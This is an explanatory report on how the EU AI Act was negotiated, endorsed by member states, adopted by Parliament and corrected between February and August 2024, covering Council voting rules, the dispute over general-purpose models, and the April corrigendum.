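# How the EU AI Act was adopted and published, February to August 2024

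## How an EU regulation becomes law, and where the AI Act stood in December 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains. It regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, as large language models do, according to their capabilities. The Act bans some practices. *Artificial intelligence act*, the Council of the EU's press release on the December 2023 deal, lists examples including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. High-risk systems, such as some used in policing, workplaces and education, may enter the EU market only if they meet requirements such as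 those on data quality and technical documentation. Lighter transparency rules require companies to disclose, for example, that AI generated a piece of content. Developers of general-purpose models also have transparency duties, and those with the most powerful models must address the systemic risks these pose. The Act does not regulate most other AI.

Negotiators announced a deal on the AI Act in December 2023. Parliament voted on it in March 2024, the Council voted in May, and it became binding law in August. News reports have called it a "law" at nearly every one of these stages, and telling the stages apart takes some knowledge of how the EU legislates.

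### The institutions

The European Commission is the EU's executive. It has one member from each of the 27 member states and represents the interest of the Union as a whole. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law, according to the European Parliament's *Handbook on the Ordinary Legislative Procedure* (2020).

Citizens directly elect the European Parliament, which had 705 members when it dealt with the AI Act. One or more committees do the detailed work on each proposal, and a member called the rapporteur steers the text and leads Parliament's side in negotiations.

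The Council of the EU consists of national ministers, and the subject under discussion determines which ministers attend. (The European Council, where heads of state and government meet, is a separate body and does not pass laws.) A different member state holds the presidency every six months and chairs the Council. Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, prepares the Council's decisions. More than 150 working parties and committees, made up mostly of national experts, work below Coreper. Governments do most of their bargaining in Coreper and these groups. Only the Council itself formally votes, but once Coreper has agreed on a text, it goes to the ministers as an "A" item, which they approve without debate unless a government asks to reopen it.

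### From proposal to first-reading agreement

The AI Act went through the ordinary legislative procedure, the EU's standard way of making laws. Parliament and the Council must both approve the same text. Article 294 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* sets out the steps. The Commission sends its proposal to both institutions. Parliament acts first and adopts a position by a simple majority of the votes cast. If the Council approves that position, the law passes in Parliament's wording and the procedure ends.

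If the Council does not approve, it adopts its own position and the file moves to a second reading, which has stricter rules. The first reading has no time limit, but in the second Parliament has three months, extendable to four, and needs a majority of all its members (353 of 705) to amend or reject the Council's text. If the two still disagree, a Conciliation Committee with equal numbers from each side has six to eight weeks to write a joint text. If it fails, the proposal is not adopted.

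Parliament has to vote before the Council does, and if its text departs from what governments can accept, even on one article, the file goes to a second reading. To avoid this, Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate a common text beforehand in closed meetings called trilogues. They work mainly from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise. The result is a provisional agreement, which binds nobody until both Parliament and the Council adopt it. Coreper confirms the agreement in a letter to the chair of the responsible committee in Parliament. The committee approves it, the full Parliament adopts the agreed text as its first-reading position, and the Council completes the first-reading agreement by accepting that position unchanged.

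The EU treaties do not mention trilogues. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) traces them to informal meetings in the 1990s, and they have since become routine. In the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, 86% of proposals passed at first reading, although 118 of the term's 415 files needed no trilogue. Critics object that the real decisions are made behind closed doors. Members of Parliament can still propose amendments to a provisional agreement when it reaches the full chamber, but they rarely do, because any amendment that passed would force a renegotiation with the Council. In *De Capitani v European Parliament*, a 2018 case on access to trilogue documents, the EU's judges observed that the legislators mostly adopt trilogue agreements without substantial amendment. A provisional agreement is therefore a very good predictor of the final law, though it has no legal force of its own.

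### Counting votes in the Council

The Council needs a qualified majority to approve Parliament's position, or unanimity if the Commission opposes the text. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, a qualified majority requires votes in favour from at least 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against.

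Opponents can therefore stop a law in two ways. Thirteen states of any size can deny it the fifteen votes it needs. A smaller group can form a blocking minority by withholding support, if it includes at least four states that together hold more than 35% of the EU's population. Because of the four-state minimum, three states cannot block a law by themselves, however large they are. If the other 24 vote in favour, it passes even if they represent less than 65% of the population. These rules mattered for the AI Act because some large member states disliked parts of the December deal.

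### Lawyer-linguists, and why the wording of a regulation matters

After negotiators reach a compromise, lawyer-linguists, EU staff who check a law's drafting and make its language versions match, prepare a text that can be voted on in every official EU language. According to the European Parliament's handbook, they first insert the agreed changes into the Commission's proposal, in the language of the negotiations, and send the result for translation. Lawyer-linguists from Parliament and the Council then revise the original to follow the EU's drafting rules, consulting Parliament's negotiators and national experts where necessary. Finally, they make the other language versions match the revised original. The process usually takes eight weeks from the date of Coreper's letter.

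All of this should happen before Parliament votes, since in principle nobody changes a text after the vote. In exceptional cases, the lawyer-linguists finish afterwards, and Parliament then has to approve a corrigendum. A corrigendum formally corrects errors in an adopted or published text and must not change its substance. The AI Act took this route, which normally takes significantly longer, according to the handbook.

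Precise wording matters especially here because the AI Act is a regulation. The EU's other main type of law, the directive, sets a result and leaves each country to reach it through national legislation, so a national parliament can clarify the wording. A regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States" under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. People and companies must follow the EU text itself. A company in Lisbon reads its duties in the Portuguese version and a court in Helsinki may apply the Finnish one, so a mistranslation is a mistake in the law. Member states still have practical work to do under the AI Act, such as setting up national supervision, but the regulation does not need their parliaments' approval to take effect.

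### Five events that are easy to confuse

After adoption, the presidents of Parliament and of the Council sign the law, and the EU publishes it in the Official Journal, its gazette. Under Article 297 of the same treaty, it enters into force on the date it specifies or, if it specifies none, on the twentieth day after publication.

| Event | Who acts | What changes legally | Date for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
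| Political agreement | Negotiators, in a trilogue | Nothing; the deal is provisional | 8–9 December 2023 |
| Adoption | Parliament, then the Council | The legislators' decision is complete, but the law does not yet bind anyone | 13 March and 21 May 2024 |
| Signature | The presidents of both institutions | The law is ready for publication | 13 June 2024 |
| Entry into force | Nobody; it follows from publication | The text begins to exist as binding law | 1 August 2024 |
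| Application | Nobody; the law itself contains the dates | People and companies must obey the duty in question | In stages, from 2025 |

On the night of the deal, Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, published a statement headed "The European AI Act is here!", although the Act was not yet law.

The last two rows cause more trouble in practice. Entry into force is the day on which a published law becomes binding. An application date is the day from which people must obey a given duty in it, and it can fall years later to give companies and authorities time to prepare. Under the December deal, the Act was to apply two years after its entry into force, with exceptions for specific provisions. A company with a high-risk system would thus spend a long period under a law that was in force but did not yet require it to do anything about that system.

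### The AI Act from April 2021 to December 2023

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. According to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the proposal was based on Article 114 of the treaty, which covers the single market, and Article 16, which covers data protection. The European Economic and Social Committee, the Committee of the Regions and the European Central Bank each gave an advisory opinion before the end of 2021.

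On 6 December 2022 the Council agreed its "general approach", the mandate for its negotiators. Parliament's plenary adopted a long set of amendments to the Commission's text on 14 June 2023, and trilogues began at once. The June vote gave Parliament's negotiators a position to defend but did not complete its first reading under Article 294, so Parliament had to vote again in March 2024.

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added one. In *Statement by Commissioner Breton*, Breton (2023) said that the legislators had adjusted the text to account for consumer applications that did not exist in 2019 and had since gained a vast user base. He also complained that some companies, backed by countries outside the EU, had tried to discourage the EU from legislating.

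General-purpose models and police use of facial recognition were among the hardest points in the last trilogue, which opened on Wednesday 6 December 2023. The first session ran for 22 hours, according to a news report on Michigan Public's site (2023), and the negotiators resumed on Friday 8 December. That day, after 32 hours of talks, they still had to find a balance on prohibited practices, Agence Europe reported in *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. They reached a provisional agreement shortly before midnight, after about 37 hours of talks. The Council issued its press release on 9 December, and sources date the agreement to either 8 or 9 December.

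The negotiators settled on two tiers for general-purpose models, with transparency requirements for every model and stricter rules for those powerful enough to pose systemic risks. As a compromise on facial recognition, they agreed to let police identify people in public places in real time by their faces or other biometric data, but only to help victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or a comparable danger, or to find suspects in the most serious criminal cases. Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

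EU laws that passed at first reading between July 2019 and December 2022 took 13 months on average, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024). By December 2023, the AI Act had been in progress for almost 32 months, more than twice that average, and neither the Parliament nor the Council had adopted it.

### What remained, and the election deadline

The law was still unfinished when the negotiations ended. The Council of the EU said in its press release that technical work would continue for some weeks "to finalise the details of the new regulation". The presidency, which passed from Spain to Belgium on 1 January 2024, would then submit the full text to Coreper, where several governments still had objections. After that, the text would need checking by lawyer-linguists, votes in Parliament's committees and plenary, the Council's approval, signature and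 publication.

Europeans were to elect a new Parliament on 6–9 June 2024, and the outgoing one would hold its last session on 22–25 April. Table.Media's *102 open legislative proposals* (2024) counted 102 unfinished EU laws in mid-January and gave 9 February as the deadline for ending their trilogues, so that translation and final editing could be complete in time for that session. The AI Act's trilogue had already ended, which put it ahead of many other files, but it still had little time to spare. Coreper's letter had to go out by about 26 February to give the lawyer-linguists the usual eight weeks before the session, and they were working on dozens of other laws at the same time. Parliament adopted more than 80 files in the April session, according to Ferguson and Sochacka's *Plenary round-up* (2024).

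Twenty proposals that Parliament had already voted on, including a major regulation on the cybersecurity of digital products, had to wait for the new Parliament because their linguistic review was incomplete at the elections. The new Parliament approved the corrected texts only on 17 September 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament approves legislative proposals under corrigenda procedure* (2024), and the Council still had to adopt them.

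## The member states' endorsement of 2 February 2024

On Friday 2 February 2024, eight weeks after the December deal, the ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed the text of the AI Act in Coreper. Their support was uncertain until that week because four governments with objections together had enough votes to block the law. France, Germany and Italy had resisted the rules on general-purpose models since November, and Austria had separate objections on data protection and police use of biometrics.

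### The argument over general-purpose models

The dispute predated the deal, as Italy, France and Germany had set out their position in November 2023, during the trilogues, in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They welcomed a comprehensive law on AI systems, but they wanted it to regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself. They argued that the risks lie in the uses, a point that Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* identifies as central. By that reasoning, a company selling software that ranks job applicants should face strict rules, but the developer of the language model inside the software should not.

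The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" of the models themselves through codes of conduct. The EU would introduce penalties only after systematic breaches of the codes and a proper analysis of the failures, according to a Euractiv report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2023).

The three governments had an industrial interest in the principle. Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the negotiations for the news site Euractiv, reported that they did not want to hold back promising European start-ups that might challenge American companies. He named France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, while Italy had no leading AI start-up.

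Germany, France and Italy, however, preferred commitments that covered large and small providers alike. Parliament had suggested a code that would bind only the major providers, most of them American. Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) reports that the three countries worried customers would then trust the smaller European providers less and buy less from them.

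Parliament was united in wanting binding rules. Bertuzzi reported that its negotiators considered it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful models and leave the whole regulatory burden on smaller companies. A small company that built a high-risk product on someone else's model would have had to meet the Act's requirements, while the model's developer would have been subject only to a code of conduct. When the three governments pressed the Spanish presidency to change course, Parliament's officials walked out. One of them told Euractiv that the joint paper was "a declaration of war".

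The two-tier compromise of December gave each side part of what it wanted. Developers of models with systemic risk, the stricter tier, must assess those risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. The Belgian presidency explained the terms to the ambassadors in a note of 26 January, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). A model falls into the stricter tier if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), or if the Commission designates it on criteria such as the size of its dataset or its number of business users. The Council had wanted a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶, which would have covered fewer models, while Parliament had initially wanted one below 10²⁵.

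The three governments had softened the rules considerably, but they had not succeeded in replacing legal duties with codes. The deal kept codes as a way for developers to comply with those duties. The Commission cannot fine developers during the first year in which the rules apply, and models already on the market when that year begins have two years from then to comply.

### Nine days to read the final text

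Negotiators spent much of January bringing the recitals, the Act's explanatory preamble, into line with the articles agreed in December. The Belgian presidency presented the result at a technical meeting on 24 January, nine days before the ambassadors were to decide. According to Bertuzzi, most member states kept their reservations there because they had not had enough time to analyse the text.

Governments also had complaints about matters besides time. Mangin reported for Agence Europe, in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions*, that several thought inconsistencies in the definitions could cause legal uncertainty. Others asked for clarification on open-source software, exemptions and entry into force. Some wanted a narrower mandate for the AI Office, the new Commission body that would supervise general-purpose models. France and Germany wanted to revisit the rules on these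 models.

Governments could hope to influence only the recitals, because any change of substance to the articles would have meant going back to Parliament. The Belgian presidency therefore told them to accept or reject the text as it stood. France tried to delay the ambassadors' decision, but Belgium refused, partly to leave time for the legal editing and partly to limit last-minute lobbying. Some of the lobbying favoured the Act, including a call on 1 February for governments to approve it, made by a coalition of European creative and cultural sector organisations (2024) with more than two hundred members.

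The presidency's note also pointed out that the text kept all the law enforcement exceptions from the Council's negotiating mandate. Police could, for instance, begin testing a high-risk system in real conditions without prior authorisation. In exchange, the Council had accepted that data protection authorities, or bodies appointed under comparable conditions, would supervise high-risk AI in policing. The Council had moved only slightly on the highest fine, from 6.5% of turnover to 7%.

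### Could four governments have blocked the Act?

A blocking minority takes at least four states that together have more than 35% of the EU's population. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023) lists the official shares for 2024: Germany had 18.72%, France 15.11%, Italy 13.25% and Austria 2.02%.

| Governments withholding support | Number of states | Share of EU population | Enough to block? |
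|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy and Austria | 4 | 49.10% | Yes |
| Germany, France and Italy | 3 | 47.08% | No: one state too few |
| France, Italy and Austria | 3 | 30.38% | No: too few states and too few people |

Without these four states, the other 23 represented 50.90% of the population, far below the required 65%. Austria added little to the four states' combined population, but it was the fourth state needed for a blocking minority.

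The four states did not need to share the same objections, because the Council counts withheld support regardless of the reason. Austria wanted tighter limits on biometric surveillance, and France wanted lighter duties for model developers, so no single rewrite would have satisfied both.

Without Germany, the group was one state and more than 4.6 percentage points short of a blocking minority. Only Spain (10.67%) or Poland (8.37%) could have closed the gap alone, and Spain had brokered the deal. Romania, the next largest, would have brought the total to only 34.61%. Without Spain or Poland, France would have had to recruit at least two more governments within days.

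Coreper does not formally vote, so these figures are a forecast of the ministers' vote in the Council. They still mattered in February, because the presidency could hardly promise Parliament the Council's approval if a blocking minority looked likely.

It is harder to establish how close the four came to acting together, and none of the following reports describes an agreed bloc of four. Bertuzzi described French manoeuvring behind the scenes to gather enough opposition to win concessions or even reject the deal. Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU Council attempts to reassure other Member States* (2024) reported only that several governments had left open the possibility of not supporting the text. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, listed France, Austria, Germany and Italy as the states with reservations.

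### How the holdouts came round

Germany's position depended on its three-party coalition. The ministries for economic affairs and justice led Germany's work on the AI Act, but Volker Wissing, the minister for digital affairs and transport, opposed the deal. He belonged to the Free Democrats (FDP), a pro-business party whose members of the European Parliament also rejected the deal. In mid-January it was still unclear how Germany would vote, according to Table.Media. A divided government might well have abstained, which would have counted against the Act.

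On Tuesday 30 January, Wissing dropped his opposition. "I campaigned until the very end for more innovation-friendly rules," he said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024). He called the result a workable compromise and promised to use all available leeway in applying the Act to avoid double regulation. The same day, the two lead ministries announced that Germany would vote yes. Mangin reported in *Artificial intelligence* that the threat of a blocked text had "lessened considerably".

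It is not obvious what Wissing got in return. Ersen, Rinke and Chambers noted in *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act* that he claimed improvements for small and medium-sized businesses but gave no details. His spokesman told Politico that Germany had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act did not apply to AI in medical devices. But in its declaration at the Coreper meeting, the Commission promised only advice on applying the Act alongside the existing law on such devices. Bertuzzi's explanation that Wissing was isolated within the coalition and had to drop his reservations is more convincing.

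The German government as a whole presented the outcome as a success. The economics ministry credited German advocacy with keeping the obligations on general-purpose models limited and simple (BMWK, 2024). It also claimed credit for proposing regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies can test new systems.

Italy had less at stake. It held the G7 presidency in 2024 and had made AI one of its main topics, so a fight over the EU's own AI law would have been awkward. Alessio Butti, the government's undersecretary for technological innovation, called the endorsement a "historic moment for the EU" and praised Italy's contribution to it. Briganti (2024), however, wrote in *EU countries reach agreement on AI* that governments had postponed their doubts to the implementation phase.

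That left France, which could no longer hope to block the text and whose government was divided. The economy ministry led the criticism, but the culture ministry wanted to protect copyright holders and the interior ministry was content with the exceptions for law enforcement. France agreed to support the Act "with strict conditions". It wanted implementation to leave room for competitive European models, protect trade secrets, avoid overburdening companies with high-risk systems and reassess the criteria for systemic risk.

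The economy ministry said that France had changed its position "because we have been heard". According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, France had obtained regular updates of the systemic-risk threshold and a mention of business secrecy in a recital. Both were already in the text that Belgium circulated on 26 January. France may well have won the recital during the January drafting, since only the preamble was still open to influence. But France got no late change to the definition of a model with systemic risk.

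France had a better chance of influencing the Act's implementation. The Commission still had to issue about 20 pieces of secondary legislation under the Act, and seconded national experts were to fill many posts in the AI Office, which France promptly offered to host.

Austria joined the consensus without insisting on changes. It recorded its objections in a written statement, *AT Protokollerklärung* (2024), which it developed further when the Council adopted the Act in May.

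### The Commission's declaration

Like Belgium, the Commission could not change the text, but at the meeting it issued a one-page declaration promising how it would apply it, the *Statement of the Commission on the AI Act implementation work* (2024). Table.Media reported that Germany and France in particular had asked for action on the declaration's main points.

The first promise concerned products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, diagnostic tests and machinery. A manufacturer of an AI-based scanner might otherwise have to go through similar checks under two laws. The Commission promised to set up an expert group of national authorities immediately after the Act was formally adopted. The group would help it write guidance on avoiding duplicate procedures and on terms such as "safety component", which help decide whether a system counts as high-risk.

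The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. Copyright holders need enough detail to find out whether developers used their work, while developers want to keep their data sources from competitors. Under the declaration, the AI Office was to provide a template and detailed guidance that balanced these interests.

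The Commission also promised to consider how rapidly the performance of general-purpose models was evolving when it updated the parameters for them. This addressed the French fear that a fixed threshold would soon catch ordinary models. The Commission also confirmed that member states may pass stricter national laws on remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which were among Austria's main concerns.

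Most of this restated the Act. The compromise text already required the template, obliged the Commission to adapt the threshold and allowed stricter national rules on biometrics. The expert group was the main new commitment. The declaration was still useful to governments that had to explain at home why they had stopped objecting. France reaffirmed its support for the declaration in May.

Some governments still had questions at the meeting. Citing meeting documents, Kroet (2024) reported in *Commission sets up expert group for AI trade secrets, copyright questions* that Germany supported the expert group but wanted clarity on law enforcement and border control systems. France asked about trade secrets and Hungary about law enforcement. In its written *Statement of the Slovak Republic* (2024), Slovakia asked the Commission to clarify the definition of an AI system and recorded its view that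 member states remain free to regulate people's private, non-professional use of AI.

### A conditional promise to Parliament

The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2024), the official minutes, covers the AI Act in three sentences, between a directive on road-safety offences and a regulation on construction products. It records that the committee confirmed its agreement on the text and authorised its chair to write to Parliament, and it lists the statements by Austria, Slovakia and the Commission.

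The ambassadors' endorsement did not adopt the AI Act or give it legal force. The important step was the letter the chair sent the same day. Belgium's note had said the letter should promise that the Council would approve the compromise text if Parliament adopted it as its first-reading position.

The promise covered only the agreed text and any revisions by the lawyer-linguists, who had not finished checking it. If Parliament amended the substance, governments that had given way in January could raise their objections again.

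The letter did not legally bind ministers. Article 294 of the treaty does not mention such letters, and a government could still have changed its position before the Council voted. But the letter gave Parliament good reason to expect that the Council would accept the result of Parliament's vote. Parliament's legislative resolution of 13 March 2024 cites the undertaking of 2 February among the grounds for its decision.

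The letter also went out more than three weeks before the late-February deadline for starting the lawyer-linguists' usual check. Parliament's two lead committees planned to vote on 13 February, and the full chamber had provisionally scheduled its vote for 10 or 11 April.

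## Parliament's vote of 13 March 2024 and the correction of the text in April

Parliament adopted the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The lawyer-linguists were still working on the text at that point, so Parliament accepted a corrected version on 24 April, without a vote.

### The committees approve the deal

Two committees shared the file. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, was rapporteur for the Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, for the Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs Committee. On 13 February, eleven days after the ambassadors' endorsement, the committees approved the provisional agreement in a joint vote by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

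The committee chairs then put the whole agreed text to the full Parliament as a single amendment, number 808, to the Commission's 2021 proposal. The Council of the EU recorded in a note of 18 March that nobody tabled any other amendment. Members therefore had to vote on the text as a whole, and those who supported the Act but opposed its exceptions for the police could not vote against the exceptions alone.

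### The rapporteurs' case

Parliament debated the Act on the afternoon before the vote. Benifei concentrated on what Parliament had won in the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024). He listed the bans on emotion recognition at work and in education, and on using biometric data to infer a person's ethnicity, religion or politics. He also listed employers' duty to inform workers about AI used on them, and credited Parliament with the fundamental rights impact assessment, which requires some users of high-risk systems to assess beforehand how a system could affect people's rights.

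Tudorache spoke more about what would come next. He told the chamber, "The EU delivered. No ifs, no buts, no later," but called the Act a starting point. He expected AI to force changes in education, labour markets and warfare. He wanted the EU to promote its rules abroad and prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. He said he would have thanked the Council too, but it had sent nobody to the debate.

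Several members who supported the Act were less enthusiastic. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, thought it would suit a leading AI nation but did not consider Europe one, and he warned the EU against becoming the world's parking-ticket office. Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens conceded that the law was weaker than Parliament had wanted but thought it much better than no regulation.

### How the groups voted

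Of Parliament's 705 members, 618 took part in the vote. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) lists them by name, and counting the names gives these totals for each political group:

| Political group | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP, centre-right) | 153 | 1 | 4 |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D, centre-left) | 129 | 0 | 1 |
| Renew (liberal) | 80 | 2 | 7 |
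| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58 | 6 | 0 |
| Identity and Democracy (ID, far right) | 41 | 1 | 11 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 38 | 8 | 13 |
| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 |
| Members without a group | 20 | 7 | 9 |
| **Total** | **523** | **46** | **49** |

Two members later told Parliament that they had meant to vote differently. Dorien Rookmaker (ECR) had intended to vote against and Monika Hohlmeier (EPP) to abstain. Parliament records such corrections, but they do not change the result.

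EPP, S&D and Renew supplied 362 votes in favour, more than half of all the seats in Parliament, so the Act would have passed without the smaller groups. It needed only a simple majority, and abstentions in Parliament, unlike in the Council, do not count against a law.

The Left was the only group in which most members voted no, and it cast almost half of all the votes against. Its speakers objected mainly to surveillance. Cornelia Ernst of Germany welcomed the better protection of workers but argued that a long list of exceptions had since undermined the ban on real-time facial recognition in public places that Parliament had voted for in June 2023. She also criticised the lack of a ban on AI in migration and border control. Kateřina Konečná of the Czech Republic accused the Commission's president of wanting to be first whatever the consequences. She would rather the EU came second than signal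 that spying on citizens was acceptable. Sandra Pereira of Portugal said the exceptions legitimised the practices the Act was supposed to limit, and she expected employers to use AI to exploit workers further.

The six members of the Greens' group who opposed the Act included all four from the Pirate parties, which campaign on digital rights. One of them, Patrick Breyer, told the chamber that the Act regulated in detail how to introduce a high-tech surveillance state instead of protecting people from one. Clara Ponsatí, a Catalan separatist without a group, ended her speech with the words "This is how democracy dies." She said that Spain had spied on Catalan politicians with the Pegasus phone spyware, and that she did not believe governments would use the new exceptions in good faith.

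Breyer was right that the Act contains no complete ban. But it does require a court or an administrative authority to authorise each permitted use beforehand, according to Parliament's press release on the vote. Kim van Sparrentak, who spoke for the Greens, also wanted stronger bans, but she considered the limits on facial recognition one of the Act's achievements. She and Breyer disagreed more about whether an incomplete ban was worth having than about what the Act contained.

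Some members on the right voted yes partly because the ban was incomplete. Jean-Lin Lacapelle of France's National Rally, speaking for the ID group, was glad that police could use AI to search for kidnapping victims and investigate terrorist threats, and that the left had failed to outlaw systems that predict irregular border crossings. His party's members voted in favour, while all nine from Alternative for Germany, then also in ID, abstained.

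The abstentions in Renew mattered more politically. All five members from Germany's FDP abstained, six weeks after their party colleague Volker Wissing had dropped his resistance in Berlin. Svenja Hahn, one of the five, had wanted more room for innovation and stronger civil rights. She said the negotiators had improved the Commission's proposal, but she still saw bureaucracy and unclear wording, which she thought large technology companies would cope with more easily than small firms. She also regretted that Parliament had not obtained a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance.

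Interest groups outside Parliament reacted similarly. The trade association Digital Europe feared that European companies would get "tangled up in red tape", while the consumer organisation BEUC thought the Act should have protected consumers better (Kroet, 2024).

### Why Parliament voted on an unfinished text

Parliament voted on a provisional text of the AI Act, although the regulation would apply directly in 24 languages. Two days before the vote, Agence Europe (2024) reported that the EU's lawyer-linguists had neither corrected nor translated the text. According to a footnote in the adopted version, it had "not yet undergone legal-linguistic finalisation".

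Parliament voted before the text was corrected because little time remained before the elections. The lawyer-linguists' usual eight weeks ran until 29 March, but the corrected text appeared only on 16 April, ten and a half weeks after Coreper's letter. If Parliament had waited for it, the vote planned for 10 or 11 April would have slipped to the last session before the elections. Any further delay would have left the Act without a first-reading position when the term ended. Parliament's unfinished business lapses at an election unless the new members decide to resume it, but a position it has already adopted remains valid.

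Parliament made the political decision in March, before the editing of the text was finished. If the editing overran, only the correction would have to wait for the new Parliament.

This was common in 2024. In June the Council's staff listed the laws that Parliament had voted on before the elections without a linguistic check and that the new Parliament would have to correct. The Council of the EU's *Proposals under the ordinary legislative procedure expected to undergo the Corrigendum Procedure* (2024) lists 25, and its *Files under the ordinary legislative procedure expected to undergo the Corrigendum Procedure* (2024) lists another 25. The lists include laws on packaging waste, health data, platform work and goods made with forced labour.

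Parliament had left much of this work until its last session. A comparison with the Council of the EU's *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the European Parliament at its plenary session* (2024) shows that about thirty of the fifty files come from that session.

The AI Act is on neither list, because Parliament had already corrected it in April. The June list includes the cybersecurity regulation for digital products and a directive on liability for defective products. Parliament voted on both on 12 March, the day before the AI Act. The sources do not record any decision to give the AI Act priority, but the lawyer-linguists working on it finished in time, unlike those on many other files.

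### How Rule 241 works

Parliament corrects its adopted texts under Rule 241 of its Rules of Procedure. In the version in force in April 2024 (European Parliament, 2023), if Parliament has agreed a text with other institutions, its president must first obtain their agreement to the corrections. For the AI Act, those institutions were the Council and the Commission. The Council's lawyer-linguists had worked on the revision, so its staff already knew the corrections well.

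The president then refers the draft corrigendum to the committee responsible. The committee submits it to the full Parliament only if it is satisfied that there is an error and that the proposed correction is the right way to fix it. The AI Act's corrigendum is dated 16 April. DataGuidance, a legal news service, reported that the Internal Market Committee had announced it would examine the document with the Civil Liberties Committee on 18 April. According to Legal AIR's *EP corrigendum on the AI Act* (2024), the two committees did so.

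Parliament announces the corrigendum at its next session. Within 24 hours, a political group or one-twentieth of all members (36 of 705) can request a vote. If nobody does, the corrigendum counts as approved. If Parliament rejects it, it goes back to the committee, which may propose a different version or drop the matter.

Members approved the corrected text of the AI Act on 24 April by raising no objections, as Agence Europe reported in *Latest translated version of ‘AI Act’ approved by MEPs* (2024). Nobody asked for a vote. The Left could have forced one by itself, and most of its members had opposed the Act six weeks earlier, but the vote would have concerned only the corrections. Parliament's position of 13 March would have stood even if the group had won.

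### When the articles changed their numbers

The Act's article numbers changed between January and March 2024, before the plenary vote, rather than in the April corrigendum. Commentary from that winter can confuse readers because it may cite the old numbers.

The compromise text that the Belgian presidency circulated on 26 January kept the numbering of the Commission's 2021 proposal. The negotiators added letters to the numbers of new articles, so Article 52 was followed by Articles 52a, 52b, 52c and 52d. This let everyone keep using the old numbers during negotiations, but a finished law needs a continuous sequence.

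By the March vote, the Act had one. The recitals in the text that the Council of the EU circulated after the vote run from 1 upwards without letters, and recital 12 deals with the definition of an AI system, as it does in the published law. The articles now ran from 1 to 113:

| Subject | January text | March and April texts |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Article 29a | Article 27 |
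| Duties of all developers of general-purpose models | Article 52c | Article 53 |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Article 53 | Article 57 |
| Detailed arrangements for sandboxes | Article 53a | Article 58 |
| Entry into force and application | Article 85 | Article 113 |

In the January text, Article 53 required member states to set up sandboxes. Since March it has contained the duties of developers of general-purpose models, including the summary of training content. A law firm's note on "Article 53" from February therefore covers a different subject from one written in May.

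The April corrigendum also changed the numbering, but less extensively. DataGuidance reported that it corrected errors in language and numbering and repaired references. A law of this length refers to its own articles and to other EU laws hundreds of times, so renumbering is likely to make some references wrong. The March text also had gaps to fill later. For example, Recital 9 cites the directive on platform work with an ellipsis in place of its number because the EU had not yet adopted it.

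### Did the correction change the substance?

Most of the April changes were editorial. In the March text, recital 1 referred to ensuring a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights "against the harmful effects of AI systems". The corrected version inserts "to protect" before "against", which makes a long sentence easier to follow without changing its meaning.

The definition of an AI system determines which software the Act covers. In March it began with a machine-based system "designed to operate" with varying levels of autonomy. The April correction changed this phrase to "that is designed to operate", which did not affect the Act's scope.

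The lawyer-linguists also missed some errors. For example, recital 2 of the March version refers to the values of the Union "enshrined as in the Charter", and this ungrammatical phrase remains in the published law.

None of the accounts of the corrigendum reports a substantive change. IAPP's *Corrected text of EU AI Act released* (2024) says it "corrects and clarifies language". Clarifying goes slightly further than correcting, because removing one of two possible readings of a sentence arguably changes the law for anyone who relied on the removed reading.

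The correction procedure offers some opportunity to slip in a substantive change. The corrected text ran to hundreds of pages, the committees had two days to look at it, and the plenary then approved it without objection. The changes marked in the March text were those made to the Commission's 2021 proposal, so a member who wanted to know what the lawyer-linguists altered afterwards had to compare the March and April versions. Few can have had time for that in the busiest session of the term.

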